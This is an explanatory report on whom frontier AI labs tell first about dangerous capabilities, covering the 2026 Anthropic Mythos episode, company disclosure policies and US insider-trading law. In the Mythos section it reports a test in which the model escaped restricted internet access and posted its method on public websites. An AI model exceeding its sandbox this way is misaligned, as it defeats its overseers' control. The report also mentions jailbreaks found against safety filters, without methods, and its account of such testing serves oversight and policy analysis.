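# Who should learn about dangerous AI capabilities first: investors, regulators or the public

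## Dangerous capabilities and the people who can be told of them

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are called frontier developers, or labs. They test their models for abilities that could do severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems, helping someone make a biological weapon or getting around human oversight. When a company finds such an ability, almost nobody outside it knows, and the company must decide whom to tell, in what order and on what terms.

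Each option has a drawback. Officials who hear early can prepare, but they can also delay the product. Software makers can repair their programs, provided that none of them leaks the news first. Investors may put in more money, but they may also trade on the information. Publication informs everyone at once, including attackers. If the company stays silent, nobody outside it can do anything about the danger. Securities law, reporting statutes and the company's own policies determine part of the order in which it tells these groups, and its managers decide the rest. The public record contains no case of a lab briefing investors on a dangerous capability before any government knew of it.

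In a post about critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI committed to working with "relevant government agencies" and selected safety organisations to test its Astra model. It also said it was monitoring every use of Astra as an agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own), including during training.

### What counts as a dangerous capability

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or people lost control of the model. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) listed nine kinds in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, among them cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, manipulation, building new AI systems and self-proliferation, which includes a model copying itself out of its developer's control. They were concerned with harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. They also distinguished capability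 from propensity, a model's tendency to use its abilities harmfully. A model that can write working attack code has the capability even if it has refused every such request so far.

Companies turn this idea into thresholds. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* classes a capability as High if it could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and as Critical if it could open unprecedented new ones. Thresholds give companies a specific event to report as capabilities gradually improve, but people disagree about where to set them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system and draws on interviews with 66 experts, many of whom independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. Vague definitions can lead companies to report too much, for fear of liability, or too little, for fear that legal protections will not cover them.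 They also make it easier for a company to decide that it has nothing to report.

A software vulnerability is a flaw in one product, such as an error in a web browser that lets an attacker run code. The browser's maker can write a patch, and once users install it, knowledge of the flaw loses most of its value. A dangerous capability can't be patched this way. The model's developer can train it to refuse requests or limit who may use it, but the ability remains in the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. As training gets cheaper, other developers will probably reach the same ability. A single capability can also expose many vulnerabilities, most of them in other companies' products.

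An incident is harm, or a near miss, that has already happened. A model can have a dangerous capability for months without causing an incident, and even a weak model can cause one. Shevlane and colleagues use "incident reporting" more broadly, to include sharing worrying test results before anything has gone wrong.

The capabilities customers pay for are often the ones that worry the safety team. As *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* points out, a model that could find unknown flaws and cripple critical infrastructure could also help defenders find and patch those flaws. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) accordingly treats capability as only "an imperfect proxy for risk", though one that is easier to measure than risk itself. More important for markets, Shevlane and colleagues observe that results on dangerous-capability tests tend to track a model's overall ability,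 so a competitor who sees them can work out that it is falling behind. An investor could draw the same inference. A security official and a fund manager would both want to know each of two things Anthropic disclosed about its Mythos Preview model. According to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026), the company disclosed a leap in the model's cyber capabilities before releasing it, and separately reported that the model had raised staff productivity fourfold on average.

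### When a company comes to know

The first signs of a dangerous capability can appear during training, long before there is a product. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing smaller models before the training run and evaluating the model at regular intervals during it. In a worked example in *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, a developer discovers partway through a run that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without human help. At that point the company can still alter or stop the run. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development for models that reach the Critical threshold.

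Even internal testing of a finished model often does not settle whether it has a dangerous capability. Anthropic (2026) judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 fell short of a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming "increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google sets alert thresholds slightly below its critical levels, so that staff get a warning before a model reaches them. A regulator or court that later asks exactly when a company knew of a dangerous capability may not get a clear answer.

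Internal deployment, a company's own use of a model it has not released, often comes next. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues define it differently, counting any model that does privileged work inside the lab, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can also use it. Outsiders cannot see how long such a model works unsupervised or how many of its changes a human expert reviews. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), AI companies release information about internal use only when they choose, whereas drug companies must give the US regulator their trial protocols before and during testing. That is now slightly too strong, because California requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

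A few early customers or testers usually get a model before everyone else. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company may skip its full assessment of critical capabilities before a small private release to particular groups if its governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Trusted testers can therefore be using a model before Google has fully assessed how dangerous it is.

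People continue to discover what a model can do even after its general release, and users sometimes find out before its maker does. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step greatly improved its performance.

Governments have a particular reason to want early warning of dangerous capabilities. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) rates both the development and the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips, Barnett writes, but a cluster with only a few can run the finished model, and no state could readily prove to another that it had deleted every copy. The argument is strongest for models whose weights have been published or stolen, because a company that runs a model only on its own machines can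 still withdraw it from customers.

### Who can be told, and what they can do

| Audience | What it can do with the knowledge | The least it needs in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| Board of directors | Delay or stop training or release | Full test results |
| Investors | Fund the company or hold back; trade | One sentence |
| Partners, such as cloud providers and software makers | Repair flaws, guard the weights, refuse to host the model | Technical detail, sometimes access |
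| Outside evaluators | Test the company's claims and its safeguards | Access to the model |
| Security agencies | Judge who could exploit the capability; protect vital systems | Access, or full results |
| Regulators | Order tests, restrict release, impose penalties | Full results |
| The public | Prepare, change what it buys, protest, vote | A summary it has reason to believe |

A sizeable group inside Anthropic learns about dangerous capabilities before anyone outside does. Under the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each Risk Report, a periodic account of the dangers the company's models pose. They then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At least 200 employees receive the final text unredacted.

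Governments and companies with something to repair can take most of the useful actions. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists examples of what officials can do, including checking whether the electricity grid needs hardening, ordering tests of similar models, pressing DNA-synthesis firms to screen their orders and warning allied governments. The paper's plan works only if hostile actors do not yet know that the capability exists or cannot get a model that has it. Each additional audience makes a leak more likely. Telling security agencies creates another problem, because an agency that learns of a way into foreign computers may prefer to use it. The paper also proposes ways for the US government to signal credibly that it does not intend to turn a capability into a weapon, which implies that other states would suspect it of planning to.

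The same proposal sorts defenders into government agencies, AI companies and other organisations that can protect something, such as cloud providers and universities. It does not count investors as defenders simply because they invest. But a strategic investor, meaning a shareholder that is also a supplier, customer or tester of the lab, can also be a defender. For example, a cloud provider that stores the lab's model weights needs to know how closely to guard them. If it also owns shares in the lab, the lab cannot tell it without informing an investor.

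Investors have some power to restrain a company because they can refuse it money, but they can also press it to release models sooner. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers not to make investors firm promises about when a particular model will ship, because a bad test result should be able to delay it. An investor who hears of such a result learns that the product is powerful and that it may be late.

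### Access, results, summaries and warnings

A company can let outsiders use the model, give them its full test results, write them a summary, or only warn them that something has changed.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, in which testers put questions to the model and read its answers, from grey-box access to some of its internal workings and white-box access to all of them, including the ability to retrain it. It also grades how much background information and time testers get. Testers with limited access get false negatives, missing dangerous capabilities that the model has. If they have only the commercial product, its safety filters can also hide what the underlying model can do. Testers also often have little time. Apollo Research, an evaluation group, and the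 UK government's AI institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the longest reviews in the paper's taxonomy run past 20 working days.

Giving government testers access to an AI system's safeguards can help its developer fix them. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), non-public versions of the filters that block dangerous requests. The testers found ways around the filters that they could not have found from a written summary, including universal jailbreaks, which defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used these findings to strengthen the filters.

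For internal models, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues recommend giving the public high-level summaries and giving regulators and trusted third parties the sensitive detail through secure channels. This protects trade secrets and may keep rivals from speeding up in response, but it lets the company choose what the public reads. Outside testers are a partial and so far weak check on that choice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the published safety policies of twelve companies and found that none committed to letting external evaluators report independently and without suppression.

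Even a warning without technical details reveals that a capability is possible. Shevlane and colleagues draw a comparison with the atomic bomb, whose most valuable secret in the 1940s, by one account, was that it could be built. They caution that published results could prompt investment in new weapons programmes.

Suppose a lab tells its largest shareholders on Monday that a new model is far better at finding software flaws, and gives a security agency the model itself on Thursday. The shareholders can trade on the news but, unlike the agency, they cannot find out which hospitals or power stations are exposed. A three-day lead gives them a large advantage over other traders. Three extra days would matter to the agency only if attackers were about to obtain the same ability.

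### Private and listed companies

The value of that one sentence also depends on whether the lab's shares trade on a stock exchange. A private company sells shares to a limited circle of investors, tells them what their contracts entitle them to know and, in the United States, generally doesn't have to publish regular financial reports. Its investors often can't resell their shares quickly, but they can trade shares in other companies, such as a listed software maker whose product the model can break. A listed company files regular public reports, and the public can trade its shares throughout the trading day. Regulation FD, a US rule adopted in 2000, requires a public company that gives important unpublished facts to market professionals, or to shareholders likely to trade, to publish those facts too.

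Google's parent company, Alphabet, is publicly traded, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic were both private when they issued their 2025 safety policies. One model's test results may hardly move Alphabet's share price because the group also has a vast advertising business, but they could be the most important news of the year for a company that sells little besides its models.

### What the companies have promised to tell governments

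The twelve safety policies are mostly vague about whom the company will tell. In a 2026 revision of their assessment, Stelling and colleagues scored each policy against 65 criteria taken largely from older high-risk industries, and overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. On sharing information with governments and other companies, Anthropic and the Emirati firm G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. Seven of the twelve scored 25% or less. Weak policies used words such as "may" and "aim to", or treated outsiders as a source of advice without promising to tell them anything. Between February and August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI weakened its commitment from notifying law enforcement "immediately" to "we may notify". The scores measure written commitments, and a company's conduct can be better or worse. OpenAI scored only 10%, for example, but was one of the companies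 that gave government testers its unpublished filters.

Anthropic's high mark is based on a promise in version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed more than the baseline safeguards then in force. For models that it did not release publicly, the company said it would "likely" share evaluation details with the government instead. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version, 3.4, in force since July, has no equivalent promise. It does commit the company to publishing an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. That rule covers misaligned models and automated research, so a leap in hacking ability alone would not trigger it. Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate documents,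 so the removal of the promise does not prove that it has stopped telling officials.

Google's clause is still in force but heavily qualified. If a model reaches a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety", Google says "we aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities", where doing so will help the safety of frontier AI. Google judges whether each condition holds, so if it concludes that its safeguards have dealt with the risk, the clause does not apply, even though the capability exists. The information it shares "may include" test results and plans for reducing the risk.

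OpenAI (2026) published another document in May, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union. In it, the company commits to considering feedback from the US government, the European Commission and other agencies in its risk assessments, "where appropriate". That makes officials advisers, and the company may tell them only what it thinks they need to know to answer its questions. Neither Google's clause nor Anthropic's old one set a deadline, and neither would have stopped the company concerned from telling its investors first.

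## What investors, officials and the public were told, and when

The fullest public account of who learned about a dangerous AI capability, and when, concerns Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. Anthropic kept the model off general sale until June 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The account comes from the company's statements, an accidental leak and reporters who often relied on unnamed sources. It contains far more about officials and the public than about investors.

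### From training to the leak

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on X on 21 October that the company first had models of the Mythos class in February, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). The model's system card, the technical report that a developer publishes alongside a model, says that Anthropic let its own staff use an early version on 24 February, after a review of whether the model behaved as intended. Neither date shows when the company understood how well the model could hack. Its testers could have learned this during training, or some weeks after staff began using the model.

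The public learned about Claude Mythos by accident on 26 March. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files in a data store that anyone could search, and two security researchers found them. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that the files included a draft blog post announcing the model. The draft described it as "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond. Anthropic planned to give some organisations early access so that they could strengthen their code.

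Anthropic's statement to Fortune that day was milder. The company acknowledged "meaningful advances in reasoning, coding, and cybersecurity" and said a small group of "early access customers" was testing the model. It did not name the customers or say what it had told them, and some could have been shareholders. The draft already had headings and a publication date, so Anthropic evidently meant to issue the stronger warning itself. The leak made that warning public about two weeks sooner.

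The same files described an invitation-only retreat in the English countryside, where the chief executives of large European companies would hear from lawmakers and try unreleased Claude capabilities. Anthropic told Fortune that the event was part of a series it had run over the past year. According to *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (Olson, 2026), Amodei was due to meet about 50 of these executives in Oxfordshire in May, but he cut his European trip short because of the demands of Mythos. What the guests saw is unknown, and it may have had nothing to do with hacking, but Anthropic was prepared to show unreleased work to people it hoped to sell to.

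### The announcement and the briefings

On 7 April, Amodei declared Mythos too powerful to make widely available yet, according to *Mythical monster* (2026), an *Economist* article. Anthropic published the system card and gave access to selected technology and security companies. The card was unusually frank. Axios' *The wildest things Anthropic's Mythos pulled off in testing* highlighted an incident in which the model broke out of restricted internet access during a test and posted details of its method on obscure public websites. Ordinary readers could learn a good deal from this, but they could not try the model and had to take the company's word for the results.

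The warning caused panic among executives and government officials, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic releases ‘safe’ version of its Mythos AI technology* (2026). The panic might mean that officials had heard nothing beforehand, or equally that a few had and the rest of the government learned of the model from the news.

Anthropic has confirmed that it briefed the Trump administration about Mythos, but it is not clear when it first did so. This is the most important gap in the timeline. If the company briefed officials in February or early March, the government heard before the public and perhaps before any outside customer. If it waited until after the leak, officials could have first read the main warning in a business magazine.

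Anthropic and the government were already in a dispute, and the Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic's AI safety paradox*). By 17 April Amodei had met the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, to try to end the dispute. *Anthropic's Mythos Model* (2026), a summary on a personal website, attributes the government's interest in the model to the same hacking ability that kept it from the public. On that account, officials wanted to use the model as well as prepare for it, which gave Anthropic something to bargain with.

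Congress got a detailed account after the public got the system card. In late April, Anthropic and OpenAI gave separate classified briefings to staff of the House Homeland Security Committee. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* described the briefings as among the first that lawmakers had received on the new models' cyber threats. OpenAI, which was releasing its GPT-5.4-Cyber model in tiers, said it had also briefed the White House and several other committees that week. Anthropic said it regularly briefs congressional staff on what its models can do, so some of them may have known earlier. Both companies were still working with federal agencies to give them access to the models.

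At least part of the US government had access to Anthropic's Mythos model by June. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards against misuse in hacking and biology. South China Morning Post's report on the release, *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026), named the US government as an example of the organisations that had already been able to use Mythos.

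In his October post Amodei said that until the June release only a small group of partners working on cyber defence could use the model. He wrote of this wait, "We likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead." He was answering a critic, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, so he had good reason to stress what the company had given up by being cautious. The leaked draft from March had also given two practical reasons for the wait: the model was expensive to run and was not ready for general release. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reproduced the post, accepted that the decisions Amodei listed had set the company back. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he argued that in several cases other legitimate considerations had forced the company to make them.

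### Amazon's discovery and the export controls

Two days after Fable 5's release, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders was discussing a weakness in it with the Treasury secretary. The most detailed account is Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), for which Fortune spoke to more than half a dozen people on various sides.

Researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak while stress-testing the new model. According to their documentation, it let users obtain information that could help in a cyberattack. Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call scheduled some time earlier to discuss something else. They encouraged him to take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because attacks using it might endanger the financial system.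 Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day and described the jailbreak, but also said that the cyber capabilities of every lab's leading models worried him.

On Friday the administration told Anthropic to fix the jailbreak or take the models off the market, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes. The government then imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States, where US rules still treat giving them controlled technology as an export. Anthropic read the order as an effective ban, and that evening it cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the newest version of the model restricted to vetted companies. The US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model.

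Accounts differ on how much warning Anthropic had. A source familiar with the company told Fortune that the government had given no earlier sign that it considered the export of Fable a national security threat. But according to a headline summary beside The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*, an official said the order was specific to Anthropic's response to the government's concerns and was unlikely to extend to other companies. This suggests the official thought Anthropic had been given a chance to respond and had handled it badly. The official's statement also seems at odds with Jassy's point that the problem went beyond one lab.

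The dispute was about access as well as the jailbreak. Fortune reports that unease grew in the national security agencies as Anthropic extended Mythos to more companies. Officials who already knew about the capability objected to how many other people were getting access to it.

The leaders of Anthropic's security testing and safeguards teams were due at the Commerce Department by Monday 15 June, according to an Axios article about personality clashes between the two sides, relayed by the developer Simon Willison (2026). By 27 June the government had authorised limited access to Mythos 5 again, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026).

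Amazon did not need a confidential briefing to find the jailbreak, because Fable 5 was on general release and any capable security team could have tested it. Commentators nonetheless emphasized that the tip came from an investor, and Techdirt writer Mike Masnick identified the informant as "one of Anthropic's biggest investors". Amazon's size mattered more when it reported the finding. An independent researcher would also have written to Anthropic, but would not have had a call already booked with the White House, as Amazon did.

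Amazon also had conflicting interests. It owned part of Anthropic and sold Claude through its cloud service, so a ban would cost it money, but it also makes its own AI models. Two people familiar with Amazon described Jassy's calls as almost accidental. They are not neutral, though they may well be right.

As far as is known, the lab learned from an investor, the government learned next, and the public found out when the models went offline. Whether Anthropic or Amazon told any other shareholder between Tuesday and Friday is unknown. Anthropic had filed confidentially to list its shares and had closed a large funding round less than two weeks before the launch, so shareholders would have wanted to know.

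### What investors heard

No public document or news report describes Anthropic telling investors about Mythos's hacking ability before it told the government. This is only weak evidence that it never did, because presentations to private investors stay confidential unless somebody leaks them. Without the date of the first government briefing, outsiders also can't tell whether an investor presentation came before it.

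Anthropic raised very large sums while it had the model or was close to having it. The first two dates below come from *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a summary by the vendor AllMind, and the third comes from *Anthropic stock*, a page on Forge, a marketplace for private shares.

| Date in 2026 | Investment | What Anthropic had announced about Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February | $30 billion in a round led by GIC and Coatue, valuing the company at $380 billion | Nothing |
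| 20 April | $5 billion from Amazon, with up to $20 billion more tied to milestones | Its hacking ability and the system card, on 7 April |
| 28 May | $65 billion from a group that included Amazon, valuing the company at $965 billion | The same, seven weeks earlier |

Private knowledge would have been worth most in the February round. Amodei's later account gives only the month in which Anthropic first had the model, so it may already have existed when the investors signed, or it may have been a week or two from completion. There is no evidence that any investor knew the model was coming and would be far ahead of its rivals in hacking, but one who did would have had information that nobody could yet buy or read.

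By April and May the main fact was public, so a private briefing could have added only details, such as test results or a likely release date. Anthropic (2026) quoted Brad Gerstner of the investment firm Altimeter Capital in its announcement of the May funding round. He credited "Claude's latest advancements" with driving adoption among demanding customers. Investors clearly follow capabilities closely, but that does not mean they saw restricted results.

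An earlier funding round is better documented. In April 2023 the news site TechCrunch reported on slides for prospective investors in which Anthropic described a planned model called Claude-Next. The company expected the model to be ten times more capable than the strongest AI then available and to cost about a billion dollars over 18 months. It also predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for others to catch up.

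Anthropic privately told investors how capable it expected its models to become, as a reason to invest. This was a forecast about a model that did not exist, so Anthropic had no test result to report and no particular flaw for anyone to repair. In July 2023 Amodei drew on the same expectation of fast progress when he warned a Senate subcommittee, in open session, that within two or three years AI might help many more people carry out biological attacks. The two dates don't show that investors learned of the danger first, because the slides as reported were about competition and cost, and officials may have spoken privately with the company before the hearing.

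The investor meetings that reporters have described in 2026 were about money. The Information's *What Anthropic's IPO Investors Want to Know* pointed out that Anthropic's private investors could already see its growth and projections before it published its prospectus. According to The Information's *Anthropic’s Rapid But Slowing Growth Could Weigh on IPO Valuation*, the company met privately with prospective buyers of its shares in San Francisco in mid-October and reported fast but slowing revenue growth, and some of them thought it should temper its hopes for the valuation. *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*, also in The Information, reported that the finance chief, Krishna Rao, was among the executives who briefed major investors that month and tried to calm their worries. Investors worried about growth would naturally ask what the next model could do and when it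 would be ready, but whether they did, and what Rao and his colleagues answered, is guesswork.

*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth about $1 trillion by late November. On 30 November the company publicly announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model to strengthen the safeguards against unauthorised hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay could grow "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". From the announcement, investors could learn that revenue would arrive later, and everyone else could learn at the same time that the company considered the model's hacking ability a serious problem. It is again unclear when officials heard.

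### What strategic investors are entitled to

Anthropic's backers include Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, as Fortune (2026) noted in June. All four are strategic investors, since they also supply Anthropic with computing power or chips. Their rights as shareholders are limited. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes Class N stock, which is held mainly by "strategic business partners" and carries no votes except where the law requires them. Under earlier terms, Google could own at most 15% of the company and had no board seat and no right to send an observer to board meetings.

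According to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026), exhibits to the prospectus cap Amazon's stake at 12% and allow Google to tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. An investor whose payments depend on revenue presumably gets to see the revenue figures, but that doesn't give it a right to the results of dangerous-capability tests, and neither do any of the terms described here.

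These companies probably get more access to the models through their commercial relationships than through their shares. In the May announcement, Anthropic called Amazon's cloud division its "primary cloud provider and training partner" and said customers could also get Claude through Google's and Microsoft's clouds. A cloud company has to install and check a model before it can sell it on launch day, so some of its engineers must know about the model in advance. How much they learn about its dangerous capabilities depends on contracts that are mostly secret.

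The answer is clearer for Mythos. Amazon's cloud division, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the launch partners of Project Glasswing, the programme through which Anthropic gave selected organisations the model to find and repair flaws. Anthropic named them on 7 April, and they must have agreed to take part before that. Some of Anthropic's shareholders therefore knew about the hacking ability before the announcement, and possibly before the leak. They learned of it as companies with software to protect, and there is no sign that Anthropic briefed them as investors. It is not known whether their security engineers told the colleagues who manage the investment in Anthropic, or whether the government heard before these companies did.

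### OpenAI and the other labs

Microsoft, which first invested in OpenAI in 2019, is an older example of an investor with early access. It was offering OpenAI's GPT-4 model to users before the public knew the model had been released. When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, Microsoft confirmed that the new chatbot in its Bing search engine, launched five weeks earlier, was already running on it. In October 2025, the companies announced an agreement that extended Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's models and products until 2032. An investor can learn more from using a model than from a briefing, because it can run its own tests.

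In August 2024 The Information, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had also shown an unreleased model to officials. It had demonstrated a reasoning system code-named Strawberry to US national security officials that summer, according to the report. OpenAI released a first version to the public, called o1-preview, in September. The company was seeking investment during those same weeks and closed a $6.6 billion round in October. It has not been established whether its investors saw the system before the officials or the public did.

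When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it announced that this was the first model it had classed as having High capability in cybersecurity under its own safety policy. Customers, rivals and shareholders could all read the classification the day the model became available. OpenAI did not say in the announcement whom it had told during testing.

Google and Meta develop their models inside listed companies, so they have no private funding rounds for AI at which to present a new capability. They could give chosen shareholders an early warning only in a private meeting with fund managers or analysts, which Regulation FD covers. But xAI raised billions of dollars from private investors, and its presentations to them were as confidential as Anthropic's.

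## Inside information and trading on knowledge of an AI model

Someone who learns privately that a model can break into most software could try to buy shares in the lab, or bet against the companies whose products the model can break into. In the United States, the main legal limit on such trades is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It prohibits fraud in buying or selling securities, including the shares of private companies, but its text doesn't define insider trading. Under court decisions made over several decades, liability depends mainly on how much the information matters to investors and whether the trader had a duty not to use it.

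### When a fact is material

The Supreme Court defined a material fact in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute about what two companies left out of a document they sent shareholders before a vote. An omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would have thought it significantly altered the "total mix" of available information, even if it would not have changed the investor's decision.

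Much of what a lab knows about a new model is uncertain. A tester may see an alarming result months before anyone can say whether the model will go on sale. The leading case on uncertain events is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied merger talks while they were going on, and shareholders who sold before the merger announcement sued. The Court held that materiality depends on how probable the event is and how much it would matter to the company, so merger talks can be material before the two sides agree on a price and a structure.

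To illustrate the test with invented figures, suppose a software firm is worth $20 billion. An engineer at a lab knows of an unreleased model and thinks there is a 30% chance that it will ship and cut the firm's value by 15%. That loss would be $3 billion, so the expected loss is $900 million, or 4.5% of the firm's value. If other investors already see a 10% chance of the same loss, the share price reflects $300 million of the expected loss, and the engineer's private knowledge accounts for the other $600 million.

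The Court named no figure above which an expected loss becomes material, so calculating the loss can inform a judgment about what would matter to a reasonable investor but cannot replace it. The size of the affected company also matters. An expected loss of $900 million would be 0.03% of the value of a $3 trillion company, and few of its shareholders would care. The same test result can therefore be immaterial to a company that large and very material to a specialist firm whose only product the model threatens.

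A lab could not safely treat a worrying result as immaterial just because its tests were inconclusive. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), as the law firm Proskauer explains, a drug maker argued that reports of harm to patients could be material only if they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. The Supreme Court rejected that rule and returned to considering the "total mix" of information available to investors. Early evidence that a model can write attack code is similar, since investors would want to know about it long before it met a scientific standard of proof.

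Courts also sometimes define a material fact as one that would affect the market price, which is a stricter requirement than importance to an investor (Booth, 2013, *The Two Faces of Materiality*). An investor might want to know about a lab's weak safeguards even if the news would not affect any share price.

### The duty to disclose or abstain

Materiality alone does not make a trade illegal. The courts took some thirty years to settle who has to stay out of the market.

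In November 1963 the mining company Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled a test hole near Timmins, Ontario. According to Casebriefs' *S.E.C. v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co*, the core contained a higher percentage of copper, zinc and silver than the company's geologists had ever seen. The company stopped drilling and kept the result quiet so it could buy the surrounding land cheaply. Meanwhile its president, a director, its chief lawyer, another senior executive and four of the geologists bought shares or options. The share price rose from about $17 that November to $58 the following May, a month after the company announced the find.

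In *SEC v. Texas Gulf Sulphur Co.* (1968), the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, ruled against the insiders. It held that anyone with material inside information must disclose it to the investing public or abstain from trading, because investors on an exchange should have roughly equal access to such information. The company had a legitimate reason for secrecy, and its staff were not free to announce the discovery themselves, so they had to abstain. The judges treated the insiders' purchases as evidence that the core was material. They also found that a director who ordered shares minutes after the press conference had acted too soon, because the news had not yet reached ordinary investors over the wire.

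A lab with an unreleased model is in a similar position to Texas Gulf Sulphur, although that company's secret was good news for its shareholders and endangered nobody. The lab may have good reasons to keep quiet, but its employees are not allowed to trade while it does.

The ruling seemed to apply to anyone who had confidential corporate information. According to the SEC Historical Society, it remained the leading insider trading rule for the next decade. The Supreme Court narrowed it in *Chiarella v. United States* (1980). Vincent Chiarella worked for a New York printer that handled takeover documents. The documents disguised the names of the target companies, but he worked them out, bought the targets' shares and made about $30,000. The Court overturned his conviction, holding that having an advantage over other traders was not fraud in itself. Chiarella had no duty to tell the sellers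 what he knew, because he was not an employee or adviser of the companies whose shares he bought and the sellers had never placed any trust in him.

*Dirks v. SEC* (1983) is the classic case closest to a safety warning. Raymond Dirks analysed insurance shares for investors. A former officer of the insurer Equity Funding told him that the company had grossly inflated its assets through fraud and asked him to verify and expose it. Employees had already complained to regulators without result. Dirks investigated and urged a *Wall Street Journal* reporter to write about the fraud, but the reporter declined. Dirks also told his clients, some of whom sold their Equity Funding shares. The share price fell from $26 to below $15 in about two weeks. California's insurance regulators and the SEC acted only after that, and the *Journal* published its article later still.

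The SEC censured Dirks for passing on inside information, but the Supreme Court reversed the decision. The Court held that someone who receives a tip has a duty not to trade only if the insider breached a duty by giving it and the recipient knows or should know of the breach. The insider commits a breach only if he personally benefits, for example through money, a later favour or the pleasure of making a gift to a friend. The former officer wanted to expose a fraud and gained nothing. Justice Harry Blackmun dissented, arguing that the investors who bought the clients' worthless shares lost just as much whatever the insider's motive.

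The Court then extended liability to some traders who, like Chiarella, had no relationship with the company whose shares they traded. James O'Hagan was a partner in a Minneapolis law firm whose client was planning a bid for the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. In *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) the Court upheld the misappropriation theory, under which a trader commits fraud by secretly using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. O'Hagan had deceived his firm and its client. A trader who tells the source beforehand that he plans to trade on the information has not deceived it and does not violate Rule 10b-5, though he may still break a contract or some other law.

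These decisions mainly forbid trading on inside information and tipping others for personal gain. They don't establish who should hear about a danger first, or that anyone should. The Court said in *Basic* that "Silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5." A private lab could brief its shareholders on a dangerous model three days before it told a security agency without breaking this rule, as long as it didn't mislead them and nobody misused the information. Regulation FD also limits whom a listed company can tell. In the Equity Funding affair, some investors heard about the fraud and sold before the public knew, and the Court imposed no liability on the man who told them.

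### Shadow trading and SEC v. Panuwat

Knowledge of a model's abilities may be more profitable for trading other companies' shares than for trading the lab's own. Shadow trading means using inside information about one company to trade another's securities. The leading case concerns two drug companies.

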